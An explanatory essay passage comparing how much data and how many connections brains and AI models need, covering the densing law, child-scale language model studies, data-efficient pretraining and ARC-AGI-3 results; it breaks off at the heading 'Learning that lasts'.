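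According to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, counting the settings a synapse can have gives an upper bound on the knowledge a brain can retrieve from it, and only an observer with direct access to every synapse could reach that bound. But a brain can also store information by growing a new synapse in one place rather than another, and Bartol and colleagues' figure of 4.7 bits leaves that out.

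### Like with like

The figure of 4.7 bits per synapse reflects how many settings a synapse can have, so the lower figures of 2 or 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter don't show that the brain holds more per connection. The equivalent figure for a parameter is the 16 bits developers usually use to store it, and only a small part of those bits ends up holding retrievable knowledge. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

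| | Model with 1 trillion parameters | Brain with 100 trillion synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Possible settings, per connection | 16 bits | About 4.7 bits, from rats |
| Most that the network can store and retrieve, per connection | About 1 to 4 bits | Unknown |
| Facts and images remembered over a lifetime, per connection | Does not apply | About 0.00001 bits |

Hinton in effect compares the model's entry in the second row with the brain's entry in the third. If each synapse held even one retrievable bit, a brain could store 100,000 times as much as Landauer found in it. People take in only 2 bits per second, so they may never come close to filling that capacity.

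Many synapses must also serve other functions, since a brain has to see, hear, balance, move a hand and keep the body breathing, and a chatbot does none of this. Merkle adds that the brain is highly redundant, so not all of its synapses necessarily add to memory. If only 1 percent of them hold the kind of knowledge that people discuss with a chatbot, that is a trillion connections, the same number as the chatbot has, and the chatbot's lead per connection falls from 100,000 to 1,000. Nobody knows the real percentage. The thousandfold lead in knowledge has a similar bias, because it leaves out what a person knows about faces, rooms and physical skills such as how hard to grip an egg.

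Connections are also hard to count in AI models. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into separate parts and sends each token through only a few of them, so a model with a trillion parameters may use a small fraction of them at a time. The total number of parameters matters more for how much a model can know, while the number used per token matters more for the cost of running it. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model with 32 experts that used 8.8 percent of its parameters per token, and found that an ordinary model with the same total could store only 1.3 times as much knowledge.

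### The densing law

Even if knowledge per connection is weak evidence about learning rules, a forecaster might care how quickly ability per connection is rising. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) call this capability density in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define it as the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to match a given model's scores, divided by that model's actual number of parameters. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 3.

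The researchers trained six small reference models, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law for the loss on correct answers to test questions. They used larger models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a test score. By working backwards through both formulas, they can convert any score into an effective size without training a new reference model for each comparison. This assumes the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The tests covered general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

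Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development* reports that the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covered 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months. Doubling every 3.5 months is about an elevenfold increase a year.

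Some of this rise comes from training small models for much longer, rather than from progress in learning. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of it to more and better data. The first Llama models were trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The corrected Chinchilla fit implies that a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens predicts as well as one with 23 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model's density would be 2.9 without any improvement in method, although 15 trillion tokens is far outside the range of the original experiments. The densest models in the 2024 paper had densities of about 3. More text can't explain the whole trend, however, because the first Llama models had densities below 0.1 despite being trained on more than a trillion tokens.

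Scores may also rise because developers train for the tests. Xiao and colleagues say some models are over-optimized for benchmarks, and that developers often include material resembling test questions in pretraining. They tried to limit the problem by excluding models that had instruction training after pretraining, but they admit it remains. Several of them also have a conflict of interest, because they work for ModelBest or on MiniCPM, a series of small models that did well on the measure.

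Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is harder to judge because density counts only the small model's parameters. The trend is therefore weaker evidence that developers no longer need large models. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues compared several distilled or pruned models with the larger originals and found that only one, Gemma-2-9B, had a higher density. They suspect that the others had too little training.

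The most useful test of the densing law separates facts from reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year an obscure museum opened. If the densing law held for facts, scores at a given model size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month.

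Li counts a refusal to answer as not knowing, which may be a flaw. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scored like a model with 18 billion, probably because it often declines to answer. If newer models refuse more, their scores could hide some improvement in storage, but the hidden improvement would have to be large for the densing law to hold for facts. More likely, developers found ways to fit better reasoning into the same number of parameters, while the number needed to store an arbitrary date stayed about the same. If so, knowledge per connection, the quantity in Hinton's argument, hardly changed over the years in which AI improved most.

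### Waiting for 100 trillion connections

"It's just not scaled up quite as big," Hinton said of digital intelligence, according to TIME (2023). TIME reported in October 2023 that, at the rate models were growing, AI systems could have 100 trillion connections in less than five years.

Models seem to have grown more slowly than forecast. Going from 1 trillion to 100 trillion parameters in five years would have meant reaching about 10 trillion by April 2026, but the largest open model in Li's study had 1.6 trillion. Companies such as OpenAI keep their models' sizes secret, so Li estimated them from how many obscure facts each model could recall. The highest estimate was 5.3 trillion, for GPT-5.5 Pro, with a range from 1.7 to 17 trillion. The central estimate is about half of what the trend required, but the top of the range would put the forecast on schedule, and it has until October 2028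 to come true.

Matching the brain's number of connections matters less than it appears to. AI already outperforms experts at some work with probably less than a fifth as many connections as a brain. That should not have happened yet if a connection were about equally useful in both systems, but if AI's connections were 100,000 times as useful, AI should have overtaken people at nearly everything long ago.

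Parameter counts predict knowledge of obscure facts. Among 93 open models in Li's study, size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores, and a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points. On GPQA Diamond, size accounted for only about half of the variation. GPT-4.1 scored 77 percent on Li's questions, while GPT-5.4, a later and stronger model, scored 72 percent. Ranking the two by these scores, or by the sizes Li inferred from them, would therefore put the weaker model first.

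## How much more data do artificial networks need?

Large language models have learned more facts than any person, but from vastly more text. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that a child receives 10 million to 100 million words of input during early development, while many current models are trained on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. These models therefore receive 10,000 to 1 million times as much data as a child.

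Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on about 11 trillion words. Children hear at most about 1 million words a month, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). At that rate, a child would need more than 900,000 years to hear as many.

Estimates of how many words children hear are rough. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites three estimates of the total by age five, ranging from 6 million to 60 million words. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates to between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13. Even a 13-year-old at the top of that range has heard only a ten-thousandth as many words as a large model is trained on.

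### What a fair count would include

A child and a chatbot end up with different abilities. A five-year-old can hold a conversation but can't explain contract law, and much of a chatbot's training text went toward learning law, medicine and programming rather than English. A fair comparison would measure how much data each needs to reach the same ability, and would count everything a child learns from, including sight, touch and other people's reactions.

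The gap between a child's data and a language model's is much smaller if we count what the child sees as well as the words it hears. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, estimate that a newborn receives about 430,000 images in its first day, if its visual system learns from ten images a second and it sleeps half the time. At that rate, a child would receive about 470 million images by its third birthday. Their network cuts each image into 64 patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, so the child would have taken in 30 billion patches. Llama 3 8B trained on 500 times that many tokens, compared with about 300,000 times as many words as a three-year-old has heard.

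The smaller ratio understates the network's disadvantage, because most of those images are nearly identical to the one before. Sight also can't explain why children learn language so quickly, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, blind children learn to talk too.

Blind children do have people who respond to them, and Mayer Martins and colleagues tested how much that kind of feedback might help small language models. They pretrained the models on ordinary text and then had each one write 331,200 short stories. A larger model graded every story for readability, coherence and creativity, and the small models were trained on the grades by reinforcement learning. A model pretrained on 90 million words and then given feedback got better grades than one pretrained on 500 million words without feedback. The feedback stage used only 1 million words of input, in place of the 410 million extra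 words used to pretrain the other model.

That ratio overstates the benefit of interaction. The same model supplied the training signal and graded the final stories, so the student may have learned to write what that model scores highly. The count also leaves out the student's own writing, which could total 33 million tokens. Most other language skills hardly changed, and a model trained on only 20 million words beforehand gained almost nothing. Feedback seems to improve a skill that a learner has already partly acquired.

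Evolution gives the child another advantage, but the genome can hold only a little information. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits. At 2.9 bits per token, which corresponds to a loss of 2.00 nats, that is enough to encode about 2 billion tokens of text. Llama 3 8B was trained on 7,000 times as much. The genome is also too small to specify the strength of each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, because it has only 6 bits for every 100,000 of them.

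So evolution could have given babies a better way to learn, but it couldn't have given them the missing text or anything like a full set of trained parameters. A learning procedure takes up very little space. The code that defines and trains a transformer fits on a few pages.

### Grammar from a child's share of words

Researchers can measure the gap by training models on about as many words as a child hears. In BabyLM, an annual contest, they train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third round drew 32 models. In that round the organizers limited repetition for the first time, to about ten passes through the text, reasoning that no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times.

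Some of the models matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. They did worse than both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of comprehension tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, they scored close to 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. A hundred million words are apparently enough to learn most English grammar but not to learn much about the world.

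Progress has been uneven. In the 100-million-word division, no new entry beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. Its best version averaged 43.5 across all the tests, against 39.0 for the best newcomer. In the smaller division, two newcomers reached 42.3, while the best older design scored 37.4. Charpentier and colleagues found little relationship between a model's score and its training compute in either division, so the better entries led mainly because of their methods. The fourth round adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese, according to the call for papers by Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*.

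A model can do well on grammar on average and still fail on the rules that interest linguists most. To turn "The dog is barking" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "is" to the front. A child might conclude that the first auxiliary verb always moves. That rule turns "The dog that is barking can swim" into "Is the dog that barking can swim?" instead of "Can the dog that is barking swim?" Sentences that reveal the correct rule make up less than 0.3 percent of what children hear, yet children follow it consistently from the age of about four and a half. Noam Chomsky and many other linguists have concluded that part of grammar must be innate, an inference known as the poverty of the stimulus argument.

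Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 10 million to 100 million words and tested them on four rules of this kind. The smaller training sets were mostly speech. The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which each model preferred the grammatical sentence. Guessing would score 50%. The last column is for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or very roughly 7 billion words.

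| Rule | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a sentence a question can ask about | 68 | 76 | 82 | 95 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 55 | 54 | 52 | 79 |
| Whom "himself" and "herself" refer to | 53 | 62 | 73 | 78 |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 65 | 75 | 92 | 44 |

The researchers also removed the most informative sentences from the training text. Even then, transformers trained on 10 million words scored above chance on all four rules, though barely on two. This counts against the strong claim that a learner without innate grammar can't even begin to learn such rules. But the models made no progress on yes-or-no questions between 10 million and 100 million words, and GPT-2, trained on perhaps 70 times as much text, still got a fifth of the pairs wrong. A five-year-old who has heard fewer than 60 million words normally knows the rule.

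Children can't sit the same test as models, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the difference in how fast they learn is harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce that difference with three built-in biases, including practice on nested brackets before any English and a short memory that lengthened during training. These improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four rules. GPT-2 failed on "wanna" for the simpler reason that people seldom write the word. How much text a model needs depends on whether the text contains the right kind of evidence.

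### Children get faster

Children may need less data partly because they become better at learning. Frank studied 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, whose parents had repeatedly marked on a checklist which words they said. He fitted a model in which the odds that a child says a given word depend on age:

odds = constant × age^κ

The constant is different for each child and each word. Age stands in for the amount of language heard. If κ (kappa) is 1, every hour of listening counts equally, and if κ is greater than 1, later hours count for more.

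The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a child has a 10 percent chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months and has heard about a fifth more language by 24 months. The chance would rise to only 12 percent if κ were 1, but it rises to 43 percent with κ at 10.6. Older children also hear a new word fewer times before they use it. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a child of four might hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and say it the next day.

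For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. Their values of κ clustered around 1. He got the same result when he trained separate models on amounts from half a million words up. A scaling law implies this kind of steady return, because each doubling of the data removes the same share of the data penalty.

Some of the children's acceleration has little to do with learning from language. Memory, processing speed and pronunciation all improve over the same months. A parent who marks a new word on the checklist may be recording when the child first said it, weeks after the child first understood it. Frank acknowledges both problems, and a version based on what children understand would be a better test. Still, the error would have to be large to bring κ down from above 10 to 1.

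Frank also thinks children use the language they know to work out what new words mean. If so, in-context learning might be the fairer comparison, but models trained on child-sized amounts of text can't yet do it reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the circuits needed for it form only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens.

### One household's words

Corpora such as BabyLM's mix the speech of many families with books and subtitles, while a child hears mainly one household. Feng and colleagues used recordings from cameras worn by children in 20 English-speaking families and trained a separate model on each family's transcripts. GPT-2 trained on 142,000 tokens, the average for a family, scored 55 percent on a grammar test where random guessing would score 50. A model trained on all the families together, with 2.8 million tokens, scored 67 percent. On two tests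 of meaning and world knowledge, both models scored about 50 percent.

These models had much less to learn from than the children did. The largest transcript, from a single family, had 725,000 tokens, fewer than a child in a talkative home hears in a month. The results are better evidence of what models learn first than of what they would know after a whole childhood of speech.

In a follow-up, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained 144 models on 100,000 words each, drawn from the homes of 16 children. Every child's models predicted new speech from the same home better than speech from other homes. The average advantage was 0.77 bits per word, which means a typical model gave the correct word about 1.7 times as much probability in speech from its own home. Nearly all of the advantage came from words missing from a model's training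 data, such as names and household terms, although these made up only 6 percent of the test. A simple program that counts five-word sequences found much the same similarities between homes.

When the researchers kept the total at 100,000 words but drew them from more children, the models became better at predicting a mixture of everyone's speech, though their grammar did not clearly improve. Some of the data gap therefore exists because developers want a chatbot to understand far more people and topics than a toddler has to, who needs to follow only a few people talking about things at home.

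### Chicks and networks with the same view

Vision allows a stricter comparison than language, because experimenters can control everything a newborn animal sees. In the experiments that Pandey and colleagues built on, chicks hatched in darkness and spent a week in a chamber where screens showed a single object turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, the screens showed that object from new angles beside an unfamiliar one. Chicks tend to stay near what they saw first, and the time they spent at each screen showed that they recognized the first object from all 11 new angles.

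The researchers then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and trained vision transformers on 80,000 images recorded from a virtual chick moving around it. The transformers started with no built-in knowledge of space or objects. Images less than a third of a second apart usually show the same thing, so the networks learned by making their internal descriptions of such images more alike. They recognized the object from new angles as well as the chicks did, and sometimes better. Convolutional networks, an older design with a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, beat the main transformer by 7 percentage points.

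To read out the network's answers, the researchers trained a simple classifier on about 11,000 labelled images of the two objects, which is help a chick doesn't get. When they used a method without labels instead, the network still did better than chance. The amount of practice also differed. The network saw each of its 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of 8 million viewings, while a chick that learned from ten images a second for half of each day would have about 3 million in its first week. These totals are of the same order of magnitude, so the gap is much smaller than the one in language.

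The result refutes the claim that networks always need far more data than animals. People who make that claim about vision usually compare the few objects an animal sees with the millions of photographs used to train a network, and they overlook how many images a moving animal collects of each object. But the task was easy and involved one object, so the result doesn't show that networks see as efficiently as animals in general.

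### Can computation replace data?

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that each year the supply of text on the web grows about 3 percent, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. If extra compute could make up for the shortage of text, the data gap would matter less every year.

The Chinchilla scaling law suggests that it can't. A model of unlimited size has no size penalty, which leaves

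L = E + B/D^b

where D is the number of training tokens. The original 2022 constants were E = 1.69, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. With 100 million tokens, roughly what a child might hear, the loss can't fall below 4.05, however large the model is. With 10 trillion tokens the floor is 1.78. Those losses are perplexities of about 57 and 6. The corrected constants make the difference slightly larger.

| Training tokens | Lowest possible loss, 2022 constants | Corrected constants |
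|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.05 | 4.28 |
| 400 million | 3.29 | 3.30 |
| 10 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

The calculation applies the law to 100 million tokens, far outside the range of the original experiments, which used at least 5 billion. Those experiments also trained models on each passage only once, a method designed for plentiful text. When text is scarce, a model can be trained on the same passages several times.

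Repeating the training text helps up to a point. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes through the same text are almost as good as fresh text, after which the benefit shrinks quickly. Four passes through 100 million tokens would therefore be worth nearly 400 million fresh tokens, which lowers the floor from about 4.1 to 3.3. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens and found that too many passes made its predictions of new text worse, because it was memorizing the old text. Making the model bigger caused the same problem.

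They found two remedies. The first was to strengthen weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages memorization, to as much as 30 times its usual value. With this change, larger models were always better, and loss approached a limit of 3.43 as model size grew, compared with 3.75 for the best ordinary recipe. The second was to train several models from different random starting points and average their predictions. Averaging three models with 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss than the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

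The loss would approach 3.17 if the number and size of the models grew without limit, and the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The 5.17 figure is extrapolated from fitted curves. The ordinary recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match the best measured result, which came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The advantage stayed about the same as the data increased to 1.6 billion tokens.

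These experiments also bear on Hinton's later suggestion that the brain's many connections make up for its lack of experience. When text is scarce and weight decay is strong, size helps more than the Chinchilla law implies, since doubling the parameters halves the extra loss caused by limited size. But with 200 million tokens of text, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 nats of the loss that ever larger models would approach, so a model with as many connections as a brain would be hardly any better. Children must therefore have some other advantage as well.

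### How much of the gap is left?

The largest reductions so far in the data needed come from NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest that fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and rewards the lowest loss. Entrants can use far more compute than anyone normally would on so little text. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe one of the strongest methods. They train a 1.8-billion-parameter model and save a copy after every two passes through the text. Between copies, they raise the learning rate sharply so that training moves to a different solution. Each new copy learns from both the text and the previous copy's predictions. Finally, they combine the copies, giving more weight to those that improve predictions on text kept out of training.

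A simpler method, which averages eight separately trained models, reached a loss of 3.05 after 256 passes in total. The contest's reference recipe would need about 10 times as much text to match that. The new method reached 3.00 with the same number of passes, which the reference recipe would need about 12 times as much text to match. Raising the total to 960 passes, nearly four times the computation, only lowered the loss to 2.99 and raised that multiple to 12.9, so the method may be close to its limit at this scale.

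This method saves text but takes a lot of compute. The longest run used about 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND approximation. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with 3 billion parameters on 59 billion tokens, almost 600 times as much text. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, that model would have a loss of about 2.3, much better than 2.99 even allowing for differences between the texts.

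A training run on 10 trillion tokens uses 100,000 times as much text as a run on 100 million. If the best Slowrun saving held at every scale, the larger run would need only 775 billion tokens, which is still about 7,800 times as many as the smaller run. On a logarithmic scale, that closes just over a fifth of the gap. This saving can't simply be multiplied by the one Kim and colleagues found, because both rely on averaging many models and on strong weight decay. Nobody has tested either at trillions of tokens, although the fitted curves show no sign of the benefit fading.

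That estimate holds small models to the standard of a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, which is unfair because no child could match that model either. The gap varies widely by ability. It is close to nothing for recognizing an object from a new angle and for most judgments of grammar. It is probably more than a hundredfold for the rule about yes-or-no questions, because GPT-2 read over 100 times as much as a five-year-old has heard and still made many mistakes. Nobody has a good figure for the general knowledge of an educated adult.

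Forecasts often depend on how much text a model needs on one new subject after it has already read about everything else. Kim and colleagues trained a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. By repeating the text, using smaller batches and averaging eight models, they reached an average score of 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. Ordinary training on the full collection of 73 billion tokens reached 39.2 percent. Extra computation therefore replaced more than nine-tenths of the text, a larger saving than anyone has achieved with a model trained from scratch.

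## How quickly do trained models learn new tasks?

In Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiment, extra computation replaced most of the new text because the model had already been trained on a wide range of text. An adult who picks up a new card game in ten minutes likewise draws on decades of experience with rules, turns and opponents, so the fair comparison, as Hinton argued, is with a trained model rather than a network with random parameters. Trained models can learn some tasks from a few examples, and in 2026 they overtook people at learning unfamiliar puzzle games. But what they learn this way is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it.

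### Learning from a prompt

Suppose a prompt contains the list "apple: dax, hammer: wug, pear: dax, saw: wug, plum:" and the model has to continue it. The labels are invented, so the model can't have learned the answer in pretraining. In-context learning produces it in roughly four steps:

1. The network turns each word into a list of numbers. Pretraining has arranged these so that words with similar meanings have similar lists, which puts "plum" close to "apple" and "pear".
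2. At the end of the prompt, attention (the part of a transformer that fetches information from earlier tokens) compares "plum" with the earlier words. Say it gives the two fruits a weight of 0.45 each and the two tools 0.05 each.
3. The label after each word gets the same weight as the word, so "dax" has a total of 0.90 and "wug" has 0.10.
4. The model gives "dax" the highest probability. No parameter has changed, and in the next conversation "dax" will mean nothing again.

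Real models spread this work over many layers, and the weights are rarely so tidy.

Learning the task from four examples is less efficient than it looks, because the model already knew what a fruit is. Suppose pretraining has taught it 1,000 ways to sort words, such as fruits versus tools or long words versus short ones. If each example rules out half of the remaining candidates, the model will need about ten examples to find the right one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But it needed an enormous amount of text to learn the 1,000 candidates, and it will need far more than ten examples to learn a distinction that isn't among them. People doing the same exercise also use categories they learned long ago, which raises the question of how fast they would be without them.

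### People without their usual cues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a simple platform game. Players had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, but nobody told them this. The researchers changed the game's appearance but not its structure. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
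|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Dangers look like treats, and the key and door look dangerous | 6.1 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Real objects are hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All these visual cues are hidden at once | 20 |

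In the last version, people moved almost at random and died about 40 times, compared with three in the original. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. It helped people most to know that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. This was also the most basic knowledge, which babies acquire in their first months, long before they learn about keys and ladders.

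Prior knowledge therefore accounts for much of human speed, but possibly not all of it. On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, while a learning program that started with no knowledge needed about 4 million, over 1,300 times as many. If hiding every cue made people eleven times slower on that game too, they would still need only about a hundredth as many key presses as the program. The remaining gap could come from better learning or from knowledge the researchers left intact, such as that things fall and that games have goals.

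Dubey and colleagues tested four of the alterations on the program to check that the altered games weren't simply harder to see. Three made no significant difference to its performance. The fourth, making similar things look different, nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, so part of the human slowdown in that version may be unrelated to human knowledge. Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, they went straight to a princess and missed hidden rewards, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

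Programs that start without pretraining have learned new tasks much faster since 2018. EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. Its median score was higher than that of human testers with a similar amount of practice. DeepMind's earlier Atari program, DQN, needed about 500 times as much play to reach comparable scores. EfficientZero learned to predict what would happen in a game and used the predictions to plan its moves. Its successors extended the method to simulated robots, but by 2026 the best players of unfamiliar games were pretrained language models.

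### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence. A developer can buy skill by building in knowledge about the task or by supplying unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills over some range of tasks, allowing for how different those tasks are from what it has already met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies this to a ratio:

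intelligence = speed of gaining skill ÷ (experience, knowledge and built-in priors needed)

If one chess program reaches a certain rating after 100 games and another reaches it after 10 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, unless its developer gave it a head start.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. A forecaster might also care just about what a system can do, however much practice it needed.

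The definition is hard to apply to language models because the result depends on whether pretraining counts as experience. Chollet wanted tests on which acquired knowledge would be useless, and which would rely only on what he thinks people know from birth or soon after, including that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how basic shapes and small numbers work. He said nobody should use such a test on a system with more prior knowledge than that. Testing language models arguably breaks this rule, because they were trained on text about thousands of games and puzzles, although the tests remove much of the advantage this gives them.

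### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, turned the idea into a series of tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest, a set of original video games played on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. Players can press a few keys or select a cell. The games contain no words or familiar symbols, and players get no instructions, so they must find out what their actions do and what counts as winning. In the earlier *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped that counting moves would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

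Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. So although it reports that humans can solve every game, a typical person can't necessarily do so. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, which makes it a fairly demanding standard. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in the official scoring program:

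level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1.15

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and fails the last. Its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) ÷ 15, or 32 percent. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so taking very few actions on easy levels can't make up for failing hard ones.

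Only moves in the game count toward the score, so it measures how much experience of the game a player needs, regardless of how much thinking or computation the player does.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

At launch in March 2026, the four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent on games that the foundation keeps private. Official runs end a level once the model has used five times the human median. A model that barely finished the first level of every five-level game within that limit would score about 0.3 percent, so the four models had hardly learned anything. Two newer models did no better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

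The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2 percent (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). A model first passed the human baseline in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, give the November scores on the standard setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports Astra's perfect score on the adapted setup.

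| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The adapted setup changes what the model remembers between moves. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it had been surprised that Sol could solve long-standing problems in mathematics but not these games. The official harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves, was deleting the model's private reasoning after every action. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) explains that Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Sol had to work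 out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them. With these two changes, Sol's score on the public games, which are easier, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup.

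ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra's parameters are the same in both, so the 37-point difference in September came from how well it could use its earlier reasoning. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter score is the fairer comparison with them. The standard score is better for comparing companies, whose adapters may differ. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings could cause "a potential parity issue", but accepted them as long as companies report the settings and costs clearly.

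ARC Prize had originally refused to use any harness for official scores, with good reason, because the scores can depend on human guidance built into the harness. With a harness that Duke University researchers had tuned on three of the games, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97 percent on a version of another game but stayed at 0 on a different one, because the harness contained strategies that suited only some games. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99 percent on the public games with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened and use it to plan. Both harnesses guide how the model approaches the games, whereas the Provider Adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, supplies memory but no advice about how to play.

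Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. This is strong evidence that a trained model can learn an unfamiliar task from as little direct experience as a person. But the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or less than $21 a game.

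Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation thinks this happened, by accident or design, with the two earlier ARC tests, because Google's Gemini 3 referred to their color code though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, so practice on similar games should help less, but under Chollet's definition that practice still has to be counted. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, called Astra's result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He added that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and he expected it to be weaker on open-ended real-world work.

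### Learning that lasts

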